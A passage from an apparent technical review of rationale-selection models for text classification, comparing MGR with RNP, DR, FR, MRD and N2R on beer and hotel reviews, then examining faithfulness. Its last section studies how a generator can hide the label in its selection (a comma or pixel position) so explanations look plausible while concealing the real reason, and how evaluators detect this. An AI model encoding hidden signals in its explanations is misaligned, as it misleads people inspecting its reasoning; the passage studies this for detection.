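MGR's lead over the copied A2R scores is partly due to a different way of calculating F1. On aroma, A2R's precision is 79.3 and its recall 71.3, but its reported F1 is 70.0. The harmonic mean of two numbers cannot be lower than both, so this F1 must be an average of separate scores for each review. MGR's F1 is the harmonic mean of its overall precision and recall. Calculating A2R's F1 the same way raises it to 77.4 on appearance, 75.1 on aroma and 62.5 on palate. MGR's lead then falls from 10.8 to 6.3 points on appearance, from 6.5 to 1.4 on aroma and from 8.6 to 4.1 on palate.

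Liu and colleagues tested the reimplemented A2R and DMR models after every training epoch and reported the epoch with the best F1 on the test reviews, in case their settings were not ideal. They decided when to stop training MGR by its prediction accuracy on the development set, without using human markings. Choosing a model by its test score normally makes it look better than it is, so this procedure should understate MGR's lead. However, it cannot fully compensate for poor settings, because a badly configured model may not have a good epoch.

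Scores from one run are especially unreliable for palate. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022) reports repeated runs of a plain one-generator model on decorrelated reviews from RateBeer, another beer website. Its F1 on palate averaged 42.0 with a standard deviation of 26.9, compared with 62.4 ± 5.4 on appearance. Some runs must have failed almost completely. If RNP behaves the same way on BeerAdvocate, several generators could help mainly by preventing such failures rather than by improving successful runs. On correlated BeerAdvocate, MGR's palate scores varied much less across repeated runs, but so did RNP's in the copied results, where scores were consistently low with a standard deviation of about half a point.

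### Hotel reviews

On HotelReview, the gains over earlier models are smaller. CAR in the table is the 2019 model by Chang and colleagues that learns to select reasons for and against each label:

| Model | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP (copied) | 48.6 | 39.1 | 33.0 |
| CAR (copied) | 51.7 | 41.1 | 33.9 |
| DMR (copied) | 53.1 | 43.3 | 33.7 |
| A2R (reimplemented) | 43.1 | 37.2 | 33.3 |
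| FR | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |
| MGR | 56.2 | 45.7 | 40.7 |

MGR scored higher than the best model Liu and colleagues included, by 3.1 points on location, 2.4 on service and 6.8 on cleanliness. Its scores range from 0.9 points below FR's to 2.0 points above. Each test set has only 200 reviews and each score comes from one run, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful.

Despite the gains, only 37.6% of the words MGR selected for cleanliness were among those the students had marked, although it predicted the right label for 96.5% of reviews. Some of the other words may still be good reasons, because the students marked enough text to support the label, not necessarily everything that supported it, but others probably are not. *FR* describes a review in which cleanliness had to be inferred from the word "comfortable". The FR model instead selected praise for the breakfast and friendly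 staff, which often accompanies a clean room but does not describe it.

### Starting with the wrong sentence

Liu and colleagues also repeated, for palate, the test in which the predictor first trains on only the opening sentence of each beer review. The table gives the F1 scores after 10, 15 and 20 epochs of this preliminary training. FR's scores come from its own paper, and those of RNP and A2R from the study that introduced the test:

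| Epochs on first sentences | RNP | A2R | FR | MGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 57.7 | 64.0 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 27.7 | 54.5 | 60.4 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.9 | 64.4 |

After 20 epochs, RNP and A2R almost never selected the right text, while MGR scored only 2.2 points below its normal result of 66.6. This is better than the voting argument for MGR would predict, because all three of MGR's generators trained with the same misled predictor, which rewarded each of them for selecting the first sentence.

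One possible explanation is that the generators' early selections varied enough to include words about palate, so the predictor could learn from them before the generators settled on the first sentence. Whether a generator can select from several sentences may also matter. RNP and A2R selected one whole sentence in this test, so a generator that chose the first sentence gave the predictor nothing about palate. MGR selects individual tokens and can take them from several sentences. So can FR, which also avoided the collapse, with only one generator. Testing RNP with token selection would help separate the two explanations, but neither paper does this.

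Liu and colleagues present the test in their main text as evidence against degeneration, but write in the appendix that it is "more like spurious correlation". This is reasonable, because the opening sentence usually gives a real opinion of the beer's appearance rather than meaningless words.

*FR* tests degeneration more directly by first training the generator to select or omit the first token of a review according to the label, so that the predictor can predict the label from this choice alone. In the most extreme case, RNP predicted 87.6% of the labels correctly, but its F1 was only 8.8, compared with 51.0 for FR. Liu and colleagues did not run this test on MGR. MGR did badly in the similar test by Ruggeri and Signorelli on artificial strings, but that test used much smaller networks.

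### More than three generators

Liu and colleagues varied the number of generators only for appearance in correlated BeerAdvocate, at about 20% sparsity. The last column below gives the F1 of a perfect selection of the same length, calculated from the 18.5% of the text that people marked:

| Generators | Runs | Text selected | F1 | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (main result) | 20.3% | 79.8 | 95.4 |
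| 3 | 5 | 19.8% | 82.1 ± 1.5 | 96.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 19.2% | 85.3 | 98.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 19.6% | 85.8 | 97.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 19.4% | 85.6 | 97.6 |

In the main result, five generators score 5.5 points higher than three. The gain is 3.2 points when measured against the three-generator mean over five seeds, and about one of those points could come from selecting an amount of text closer to what people marked. A small benefit is still likely, because all three larger models scored more than two standard deviations above that mean. Scores do not visibly improve beyond five generators.

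Liu and colleagues state that three generators give the largest improvement per additional generator. Supporting this would require comparable results for one and two generators, but they report none for two, and their only score for one is the 42.0 copied from Yue and colleagues.

### What agreement with annotators measures

MGR learns without human highlights, so its agreement with them cannot come from imitating the annotators. This makes F1 more informative for MGR than for a model trained to reproduce the highlights. The highlights still influence the setup, because researchers usually set the target length close to the share of text that people marked. Only the test reviews have highlights, so anyone who adjusts a model's settings to improve its F1 is using the test data.

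Because the beer annotators sorted sentences by topic, a high F1 on BeerAdvocate mainly shows that the generator finds the right aspect. This is useful when the main danger is that a model predicts the palate rating from sentences about aroma. The hotel annotations are a better test of whether the generator finds the words that express the reviewer's opinion. MGR's scores are much lower on the hotel reviews than on the beer reviews, and its gains over earlier models are mostly smaller.

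The beer test sets contain so few negative reviews that accuracy is of little help in judging the explanations. For the appearance aspect, a model that always answers "positive" would be right 98.6% of the time, while MGR's accuracy in the decorrelated experiment was 86.1%.

Token F1 has other limits as a measure of plausibility. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of explanations of hate speech classifiers, notes that it ignores differences in importance between words and gives no credit for words with the same meaning. Suppose a hotel guest writes "spotless room" and later "not a speck of dust". If the annotators marked only the first phrase, a model that selected only the second would score 0. Researchers could instead measure how well a model ranks the marked words above the others across all possible thresholds. MGR's generator already outputs a selection probability for every word,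 so they could calculate this without choosing a single explanation length.

Human rationales may be an imperfect standard. According to *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (2022), they do not always contain enough information for a model to reach the right answer.

Explanations that agree better with human markings can even be less faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared three kinds of highlighted explanation. The kind that performed best on most measures showed a trade-off between agreement with human markings and comprehensiveness, an aspect of faithfulness that concerns whether an explanation includes all the words the model relied on. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because a convincing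 explanation may serve to persuade people rather than inform them.

All of MGR's results in the original paper come from English reviews with two possible labels. Ruggeri and Signorelli found lower scores on social media posts, but their networks were smaller, so their results don't establish how well MGR works on other kinds of text.

### Tests with people

Liu and colleagues did not test MGR's explanations on human users. Researchers have done so for other rationale models, with tasks that measure different things:

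- Chang and colleagues showed workers on Mechanical Turk only the selected words of a beer review and asked which aspect they were about. People guessed correctly more often with INVRAT's rationales than with those of RNP or another earlier model.
- *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reversed the task and asked people to judge the sentiment from the words that a generator had left out. If people could not tell, the generator had probably captured most of the evidence.
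- Yue and colleagues had three people with knowledge of law and computer science rate explanations for 100 criminal cases on usefulness, completeness and fluency. On a scale from 1 to 5, Inter-RAT averaged 4.29 and RNP 3.49.

The first of these tasks would be the easiest to repeat with MGR, but it again measures whether the words are on the right topic. A more demanding task is to predict the model's answer from its rationale. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), people did this for film reviews, using rationales of different lengths from a model other than MGR. When the rationale contained 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for randomly chosen words. Their accuracy began to level off only when the rationale contained about 40% of the text.

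These percentages may not apply to beer reviews, and a different model might select more helpful words. But they raise a problem for comparisons at a fixed sparsity of 10 to 20%. That range suits the amount of text annotators marked, but users may need more context to understand the same decision. So MGR's precision of 87.5% on appearance at 10% sparsity does not show that people could use its short rationales to predict the model's answer.

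## Can a single generator be corrected as well by other means?

FR has only one generator and nearly matches MGR, so part of MGR's success may come from something other than having several generators. The most obvious candidate is its learning rates.

### Two changes in one model

MGR adds generators to RNP, but it also slows the predictor, which learns at between a third and a ninth of the generators' rates.

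Liu and colleagues lower the predictor's learning rate because they expect its loss to become too large when several losses add up. But MGR averages the cross-entropies, so the loss is no larger than with one generator, and Adam would largely cancel a difference in size anyway. The lower rate therefore makes the predictor learn more slowly than in RNP.

A year earlier, *FR*, from the same research group, reported a test of ordinary RNP on beer aroma with many combinations of learning rates. The rationales usually agreed better with the human markings when the predictor learned more slowly than the generator. The best result came when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the generator's, which is within the range that MGR uses.

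### One generator with a slower predictor

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, turned this observation into a method called DR. It keeps RNP's single generator and changes only the predictor's learning rate, which it multiplies by the share of the text that the generator selects:

λ = ‖M‖/l

On beer appearance, DR selects 18.6% of the text, so the predictor's learning rate is a little under a fifth of the generator's. Liu and colleagues reason that a predictor that sees less of the text should learn proportionally more slowly. They present this as a rule of thumb and have no theory of the best ratio.

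They do have a theory of why a slower predictor helps, which concerns how sharply its output can change. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for any two inputs,

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L·d(x₁, x₂)

Here d is the distance between the inputs. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant, and when it is small, similar inputs always get similar outputs.

Suppose Z₀ is a rationale from a negative review and Z₁ is one from a positive review. The predictor outputs the probability of a positive label, with an error of ε₀ on the negative review and ε₁ on the positive one. Its two outputs are then ε₀ and 1 − ε₁, and it follows that

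d(Z₀, Z₁) ≥ (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)/L

If both errors are 0.1, the rationales must be at least 0.04 apart when L is 20 and at least 0.4 apart when L is 2. A steep predictor can thus classify reviews correctly from rationales that barely differ, while a smoother one needs rationales with clearly different content, such as praise and criticism.

Liu and colleagues compared words from positive and negative hotel reviews to check that meaningless rationales are close together. Randomly selected words were much closer to each other than words marked by people were. Their theorem assumes that rationales beyond a certain distance are almost always informative, and its conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption.

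The comparison with random words only partly tests the assumption, because a degenerate code is not random. With the code of full stops and commas, the two rationales always differ, and their word vectors could be farther apart than those of two random selections.

The experiments give more direct support. Liu and colleagues first used spectral normalization, a standard technique, to limit how much the predictor's final layer could magnify its input. Agreement with the human markings improved on all three datasets, but the predictions became less accurate. They then varied the predictor's learning rate while keeping the generator's at 0.0001. The estimated Lipschitz constant grew very rapidly when the predictor was faster than the generator and stayed much smaller when it was slower.

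This fits their account of training. The predictor can reduce the errors by becoming steeper, and the generator can reduce them by finding rationales that are further apart. If the predictor learns slowly, more of the improvement has to come from the generator.

The exact ratio seems to matter little. On the three beer aspects, Liu and colleagues tried ratios of 5, 1, 1/5, 1/10 and 1/15 with five different learning rates for the generator. They report that ratios below 1 always gave much better rationales than equal rates. Slowing the predictor did not delay training. RNP's accuracy rose faster at first on the training reviews, but not on the development reviews.

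DR can also recover from the deliberately bad starts described earlier, without other generators to correct it. In the palate test with opening sentences, its F1 was 68.2, 66.5 and 61.0 after 10, 15 and 20 epochs, higher than MGR's in the first two cases and slightly lower in the third. In the most extreme first-token test, its F1 was 59.7, 8.7 points higher than FR's.

### Separating the two changes

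The published results for decorrelated BeerAdvocate nearly fill a table with both changes. Each cell gives F1 for appearance, aroma and palate:

| | One learning rate | Slower predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 73.2 / 64.9 / 61.5 (RNP) | 84.5 / 77.3 / 67.4 (DR) |
| Three generators | 81.5 / 74.9 / 57.2 (MGR with one rate) | 83.7 / 76.5 / 66.6 (MGR) |

The RNP scores come from the DR paper, which used the same training reviews, word vectors and network size as Liu and colleagues did for MGR.

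If the table is right, using three generators while the predictor trains at full speed improves the rationales by 8.3 points on appearance and 10.0 on aroma, but lowers the palate score by 4.3. Slowing the predictor's training improves all three aspects, by 11.3, 12.4 and 5.9 points respectively. Once the predictor is slowed, extra generators don't improve the rationales further. MGR scores 0.8 points below DR on every aspect, a difference too small to matter in single runs.

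The lower left cell is uncertain, however, because Liu and colleagues say that this version of MGR used one learning rate, but not whether the predictor shared it. If only the generators shared a rate and the predictor stayed slow, there is no measurement of three generators with a predictor at normal speed.

Chance could also explain part of the differences. The run of RNP in *FR*, on the same data, differs from this one by less than a point on appearance but by 6.8 points on aroma and 4.0 on palate. This makes the palate results in the table especially hard to interpret.

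A fair test would train models with one and three generators, each with a normal and a slowed predictor, and repeat every combination with several seeds. All the generators would have the same learning rate, so that the models differ only in the number of generators and the speed of the predictor. A fifth version, with different learning rates for the generators, would show whether those differences also help. Neither the MGR paper nor the DR paper reports all of these experiments.

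Extra generators might still have an advantage on data with strong spurious correlations, because the Lipschitz argument applies only to meaningless words. Praise and criticism of a beer's taste are about as far apart as praise and criticism of its smell, so a smooth predictor could rely on the taste just as easily, even when the label concerns the smell. Liu and colleagues tested DR on decorrelated BeerAdvocate and HotelReview but not on correlated BeerAdvocate, where this difference should be easiest to detect.

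### Using the rest of the text

Other remedies keep a single generator but use the words it did not select. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* introduced a second predictor, the complement predictor, that receives only those words. This predictor is trained to predict the label, and the generator is trained to make it fail.

In the beer example, a generator that selects only a full stop leaves "lovely fresh citrus smell" in the remaining text. The complement predictor can then easily predict the positive label from that text, which penalizes the generator. To avoid the penalty, the generator has to include those informative words in the rationale.

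This works less well when the text contains more evidence than the rationale can hold. If the taste also predicts the smell score, the complement predictor can still use "crisp and bright" after the generator has selected the whole smell phrase. Training then pushes the generator to select the taste words too, so the method could make the problem of spurious correlation worse.

A2R's second predictor reads the full text instead. *FR* explains that A2R penalizes differences between its two predictors' outputs. Words outside the rationale can therefore influence the predictor that reads only the rationale, making it harder for that predictor to settle on a private code. This influence is limited if both predictors learn the same mistake, which may be why A2R failed as badly as RNP in the hardest test with opening sentences.

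FR uses one encoder, the GRU that turns tokens into vectors, for both selection and prediction, and needs no second predictor. The full review passes through the encoder, and a linear layer converts each token's vector into a selection probability. The selected words then pass through the same encoder, and another linear layer outputs the label. Because the generator and predictor share the encoder, it learns from full reviews as well as rationales, and the predictor's encoder cannot learn faster than the generator's.

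*FR* offers a proof that sharing an encoder between the generator and the predictor prevents degeneration. Adding a useless full stop to a review should not change which of the other words the generator selects. *FR* infers from this that the full stop does not change the vectors of those words either, and from that, that the encoder represents all meaningless rationales in the same way. The predictor, which uses the same encoder, could then not distinguish a full stop from a comma.

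The inference about the vectors does not hold in general, because the linear layer reduces a vector of hundreds of numbers to a single probability, and many different vectors give the same one. The proof also assumes that training has found the best solution, whereas degeneration occurs largely because training gets stuck before that point.

The experiments are more convincing than the proof. Sharing all the layers of three-layer GRU encoders raised F1 from 63.7 to 74.9 on beer aroma and from 9.4 to 38.3 on hotel cleanliness. Sharing only the first layer was not enough, with F1 scores of 65.4 and 7.6 respectively.

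### Noise and opposing generators

Storek and colleagues' method, NIR, injects noise into the selected words during training. The noise easily disrupts a code that relies on a single full stop, while a phrase such as "lovely fresh citrus smell" can lose a word and still indicate the label. But noise can also disrupt good rationales. Liu and colleagues published five-seed results for correlated BeerAdvocate in 2024, in which NIR scored 77.6 on appearance at 20% sparsity, compared with 73.5 for RNP. On palate at 10% sparsity, NIR scored 23.1 with a standard deviation of 18.6, while RNP scored 52.4 with a standard deviation of 1.2.

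CAR, the 2019 model by Chang and colleagues, has several generators, but they have different roles. For the positive label, one generator receives positive reviews and selects words that support the label. An opposing generator receives negative reviews and is trained to select words that look just as positive. A third network, the discriminator, is trained to tell the two selections apart. The negative label has its own set of three networks, so a task with two labels needs four generators.

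CAR discourages codes by making generators compete. A full stop is a poor choice for the generator that receives positive reviews, because negative reviews contain full stops too and the opposing generator can copy it. "Lovely fresh citrus smell" is much harder to find in a negative review. MGR's generators, by contrast, all do the same job and should eventually agree.

CAR's theoretical guarantee covers only tasks with two labels, and even on those tasks CAR does not consistently improve on RNP in practice. On decorrelated BeerAdvocate at 10 to 12% sparsity, CAR's F1 was slightly higher than RNP's on appearance (59.9 vs. 56.2) and palate (50.9 vs. 47.5), but 17.2 points lower on aroma (40.1 vs. 57.3).

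### Replacing prediction accuracy as the goal

In all the models so far, the generator is rewarded at least partly for helping the predictor find the label. This reward encourages the selection of spurious words. The MGR group has proposed three alternatives, all with one generator.

MCD, from *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, compares the label probabilities given the rationale Z with those given the full text X. The generator minimises

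D_KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|Z))

MRD, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks at the text that remains after removing the rationale. Writing this remainder as X₋Z, the generator maximises

D_KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|X₋Z))

The idea is that removing the real reason should change the prediction, while removing spurious words should not, because they add no information once the real reason is known.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example about judging a beer's appearance. Praise for the appearance and praise for the taste are each 90% likely if the brand is good and 10% likely if it is bad. Good and bad brands are equally common, and the label agrees with the comment on appearance 90% of the time. A positive comment on taste therefore makes a positive label 75.6% likely. But once the comment on appearance is known, the comment on taste doesn't change the probability of a positive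 label.

Their figures lead to the following average values, in nats, for three possible rationales:

| Rationale | Mutual information with the label (higher is better) | MCD's divergence (lower is better) | MRD's divergence (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless words | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Comment on taste | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Comment on appearance | 0.37 | 0 | 0.23 |

Under the mutual information criterion, a generator that starts by selecting meaningless words can improve by selecting the comment on taste instead. MRD scores the comment on taste no higher than meaningless words, so the generator can improve only by selecting the comment on appearance.

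MCD leaves the same incentive in place. Its average divergence always equals the information in the full text minus the information in the rationale, so with perfect probability estimates it ranks rationales in the same order as mutual information. Any practical advantage must come from how training works with imperfect estimates. Comparing the rationale with the full text may give the generator more detailed feedback than the label alone.

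MRD has a problem of its own when a text repeats the same evidence. If a hotel guest mentions both a "spotless room" and "not a speck of dust", removing only one of these phrases hardly changes the prediction. The generator therefore gets little reward until it selects both, which may be impossible if the rationale must be short.

MRD also trains its predictor on full texts and remainders, never on the rationales. This produces a generator that finds likely reasons in the data, but getting a classifier that decides from those reasons alone would require training another predictor on the selected words.

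*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of the usual loss, which rewards the last part of a good rationale much less than the first. A predictor turns a raw score into a probability. If one phrase raises the score for the correct label from 0 to 2, the cross-entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.13. If a second, equally strong phrase raises the score to 4, the loss falls only to 0.02. The loss therefore does little to train the generator to find the second phrase.

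To test this, Liu and colleagues gave a trained RNP predictor the human rationales from beer aroma reviews after replacing some words with random ones from the same review. Once more than about 60% of the words came from the human rationale, adding the rest did little to reduce the loss.

Their method, N2R, instead rewards the generator for the length, or norm, of the vector that the predictor's encoder produces from the rationale:

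min over θ_G of −log ‖Enc(Z)‖₂

A network tends to produce long vectors (those with a large norm) for inputs like those it has learned to use and short ones for unfamiliar inputs. In the same test, the norm grew faster as the rationale became more complete. The predictor is still trained to output the correct label.

At about 15% sparsity, N2R raised the average F1 over five seeds from 66.5 to 72.7 on beer appearance and from 65.8 to 68.7 on aroma. Combining the norm with cross-entropy raised the scores further, to 75.2 and 71.3. However, the norm reflects only what the predictor has learned to use. If the predictor relies on text about taste or on punctuation, N2R could reward the generator for selecting more of it.

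### Scores on decorrelated reviews

Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *MARE*, collected results for many of these models on decorrelated BeerAdvocate. The table gives F1 averaged over the three aspects, first with rationales about as long as the human ones and then with shorter rationales of roughly 10 to 13% of the text:

| Model | Human length | Shorter |
|---|---|---|
| RNP | 65.6 | 53.7 |
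| CAR | – | 50.3 |
| FR | 74.4 | 64.4 |
| MGR | 75.6 | 60.6 |
| DR | 76.4 | 65.5 |

RNP's three scores at human length average 65.3, not 65.6, but this does not affect the comparison. FR, MGR and DR are within two points of one another at that length. Their scores are identical to those in the original papers, so the table does not independently confirm them.

With shorter rationales, MGR falls behind both DR and FR. The results for each aspect show that this is almost entirely due to palate:

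| Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 56.2 | 57.3 | 47.5 |
| FR | 63.2 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| MGR | 62.6 | 71.2 | 47.9 |
| DR | 68.0 | 63.2 | 65.3 |

MGR scores best on aroma but barely beats RNP on palate. On appearance, it trails DR even though it selected slightly more of the text, 13.2% against 11.9%. The extra length should have helped, since people marked 18.5% of the text. A perfect selection would score 83 at MGR's length and 78 at DR's.

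MGR's palate score should be treated with some caution. Liu and colleagues do not report short rationales for decorrelated reviews, so Jiang and colleagues probably ran MGR themselves. MGR averaged 57.9 over five seeds on correlated reviews, 10 points higher than here, with nearly the same share of text selected. Spurious correlation should make those reviews harder, although there are about twice as many of them for training. An unlucky run or unsuitable settings could explain the low score, and running a few more seeds would be enough to find out.

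### Scores on correlated reviews

The best comparison for correlated BeerAdvocate combines two papers. Liu and colleagues did not include MGR when they tested MRD in 2024, but they used the same numbers of training reviews as in the MGR paper, balanced the labels in the same way, and also trained GRUs with five seeds. The table gives the mean F1 and standard deviation:

| Sparsity | Aspect | RNP | MCD | MRD | MGR |
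|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | Appearance | 60.0 ± 1.2 | 63.9 ± 1.2 | 65.7 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.0 |
| | Aroma | 43.5 ± 21.7 | 65.8 ± 0.8 | 68.1 ± 1.9 | 61.9 ± 1.1 |
| | Palate | 52.4 ± 1.2 | 53.1 ± 1.9 | 63.5 ± 1.9 | 57.9 ± 2.3 |
| About 20% | Appearance | 73.5 ± 1.8 | 82.3 ± 0.5 | 84.1 ± 1.5 | 82.1 ± 1.5 |
| | Aroma | 67.7 ± 2.4 | 72.8 ± 0.9 | 73.6 ± 1.3 | 72.7 ± 0.6 |
| | Palate | 47.0 ± 2.1 | 50.5 ± 1.8 | 54.1 ± 1.7 | 56.6 ± 1.8 |
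| About 30% | Appearance | 70.3 ± 1.9 | 73.4 ± 0.4 | 73.5 ± 0.5 | 70.8 ± 0.3 |
| | Aroma | 53.9 ± 5.4 | 60.4 ± 0.4 | 61.2 ± 0.8 | 61.0 ± 1.1 |
| | Palate | 34.0 ± 7.0 | 42.9 ± 1.8 | 43.0 ± 3.7 | 37.3 ± 1.4 |

RNP does far better here than in the results that the MGR paper copied from Yue and colleagues, so MGR's lead on appearance at 20% sparsity shrinks from about 40 points to 8.6. Averaged over all nine settings, MGR leads RNP by 6.9 points. This average is a much better estimate of MGR's advantage on correlated reviews, though it still includes the effect of the slower predictor.

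Part of that advantage comes from avoiding failed runs. RNP's result for aroma at 10% sparsity is consistent with four runs with an F1 of about 54 and one run near zero. In that case, a successful RNP run would be about 8 points behind MGR rather than 18.

MRD scores higher than MGR in eight of the nine settings, and by an average of 2.5 points over all nine. The exception is palate at 20% sparsity, where MGR beats MRD by 2.5 points and MCD by 6.1. MGR and MCD are almost level overall, with averages of 62.7 and 62.8. MGR also beats MCD on palate at 10% sparsity, but scores lower than both MCD and MRD at 30%. Training several generators is therefore a competitive remedy for spurious correlation, but a single generator trained with a different objective can do at least as well.

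The order changes on HotelReview. At roughly 10% sparsity, the scores for location, service and cleanliness are:

| Model | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP, five seeds | 51.4 | 43.1 | 35.6 |
| MCD, five seeds | 52.7 | 44.7 | 35.9 |
| MRD, five seeds | 54.4 | 46.3 | 36.6 |
| MGR, one run | 56.2 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| DR, one run | 57.0 | 47.2 | 41.8 |

MGR outperforms MRD on location and cleanliness, and DR outperforms both on all three aspects. MGR and DR selected slightly more text than MRD on service, which may have helped them a little. The training sets are the same size in all three papers, but MGR and DR need repeated runs before their lead is certain.

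Scores on the two versions of BeerAdvocate are easy to compare by mistake because both versions use the same annotated test reviews. DR scores 84.5 on appearance after training on decorrelated reviews, and MRD scores 84.1 after training on correlated ones, so their similar scores do not mean that the methods are equally good. N2R's scores also should not be compared with MGR's, because the two methods' rationales differ in length.

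### Combining several generators with another remedy

MGR already combines several generators with a slower predictor. Its generators could also work with other remedies, but the papers on DR, FR, MRD and N2R do not test this. Liu and colleagues leave applying different learning rates to other rationale models for future work. *FR* notes that a shared encoder may not suit models with extra networks. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* adds a second generator, but uses it to attack the predictor.

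N2R would probably be the easiest to add to MGR, since each generator could include the norm in its own loss. MRD would require more changes because each generator leaves a different remainder, and the predictor would have to learn from all of them. Sharing FR's encoder among all the generators could make MGR less effective, because only their final layers could differ and the predictor might receive less varied selections.

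MRD seems the most promising method to combine with multiple generators, because it changes which words the generators are trained to select, while extra generators change how many different selections the predictor receives. DR and MGR both mainly keep the predictor from relying too early on poor selections, which may be why, with a slow predictor, three generators score no higher than one.

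## Do several generators make explanations more faithful?

The argument that MGR's explanations are faithful, and not only plausible, rests mainly on the design of rationale models. The predictor receives only the selected words, so no other word can contribute directly to its output. Liu and colleagues call this property "certification of exclusion" and describe it as a unique advantage of RNP. MGR keeps it because its predictor also receives only one rationale at a time.

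### What exclusion leaves open

If the mask stays the same, changing an unselected word cannot change the prediction. But the generator computes the mask from the whole text, so an unselected word can still affect the prediction by changing which words the generator selects.

Suppose a generator always selects "citrus smell" from the beer review, and adds the comma after "colour" only when it has judged the smell to be good. The predictor has learned to treat the comma as a sign of a positive label:

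| Smell sentence in the review | Selected tokens | Predictor's probability of a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| "Lovely fresh citrus smell" | comma, "citrus", "smell" | 0.95 |
| "Faint stale citrus smell" | "citrus", "smell" | 0.05 |

The predictor never receives "lovely fresh" or "faint stale", so the guarantee holds in both rows. Yet these words determine the result. If someone replaced "lovely fresh" with "faint stale" but kept the mask from the first row, the probability would stay at 0.95. It drops to 0.05 only because the generator reads the new words and leaves out the comma.

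This code is harder to notice than complete degeneration, where the rationale is only punctuation. The first rationale has an F1 of 0.57, the same as the harmless selection of "citrus", "smell" and "crisp" in the opening example. A generator that selected all four smell words and the comma could use the same code with an F1 of 0.89, so agreement with human markings can't rule out a hidden code.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a precise definition. Let v be the positions that the generator selects, a the words at those positions, and E_v an indicator that is 1 if the generator selects exactly v and 0 otherwise. The explanations encode the label if, for selections that occur with positive probability,

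P(Y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(Y | x_v = a)

The right side covers every text with these words in these positions, whatever the generator selects from it. The left side covers only the texts from which the generator selected exactly these words. In the example, perhaps half of all reviews with a comma and "citrus smell" in these positions are positive, so the right side is 0.5, while the left side is 0.95. If the two sides are equal, the generator's selection gives no information about the label beyond the words themselves.

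### Do trained models hide labels in this way?

The clearest demonstration is in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), which studied methods that, like RNP, train a selecting network and a predictor together. One of them, L2X, selected a single pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, and its predictor then identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. A single pixel, often part of the black background, reveals very little about which digit a picture shows. The selecting network had identified the digit itself and encoded it in the pixel's position.

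To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random parts of each picture, keeping every pixel with a probability of one half. The evaluator never learns from the selecting network's choices, so the two cannot develop a code. The table compares its accuracy with that of each method's own predictor, when both receive the same selected pixels:

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
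|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The first three methods train both networks together. Jethani and colleagues propose a remedy, REAL-X, which trains its predictor only on random selections. They also prove that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels, the best jointly trained model selects at most one feature. This result assumes a penalty that grows with every selected feature. RNP and MGR instead penalise departures from a target length, so their generators have no such incentive to select a single token. They can still include a code in a rationale of the required length.

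Position codes are especially easy with digits, because a given pixel has the same place in every picture. The evidence from text is weaker. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict a rationale model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. For RNP, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on IMDB film reviews and 59.7% on shorter film comments, where guessing would give 50%. On a dataset of medical trial reports, it did no better than guessing. They also predicted decisions from the rationale's length and its number of punctuation marks and capital letters. On IMDB, these predictions were right 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% when the same counts came from the full text.

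Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these results do not prove that the predictor used such signals. A mask can also be informative because of how people write. If they tend to put praise at the end of a review and complaints at the beginning, even a generator that only picks out the praise and complaints will select different positions for the two labels. By the definition above, the mask encodes the label only if it adds information about the label beyond what the selected words provide, and their test did not measure this.

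Sensible words can conceal the real reason too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that mentions Iran and whose writer is disappointed that the film is so short. The generator judges the review negative because "Iran" often accompanies negative reviews in its training data, but it selects "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same answer. A reader would see an understandable mistake and miss the objectionable reliance on "Iran". To avoid this, they propose that the predictor first decide from the full text, and that a second network then look for words that lead the predictor to the same decision. The selection could no longer cause the decision, but the exclusion guarantee would be lost.

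Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) construct a similar case in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. An ordinary classifier reads the text, and a generator selects the three most positive or three most negative words, whichever match the classifier's prediction. The rationale looks convincing, but the classifier's decision is as opaque as it would be without one.

They also tested whether the selected words change when one word in a film comment is replaced with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". People judged that 91 of 100 such replacements left the sentiment intact and that the same words still justified it. When the prediction stayed the same, the selected words changed after 22.6% of the replacements in RNP and 33.5% in a later model. In RNP, 78.3% of these changes were at the replaced word itself, compared with 29.6% in the later model. Graduate students who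 knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about as many as by guessing.

This instability shows that people cannot easily work out why a generator chose particular words. Zheng and colleagues argue that without this knowledge, accepting a rationale is little different from accepting an opaque model's prediction. The instability does not show that the models hide labels, since two different selections can both faithfully report what the predictor received.

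### A stricter test for hidden labels

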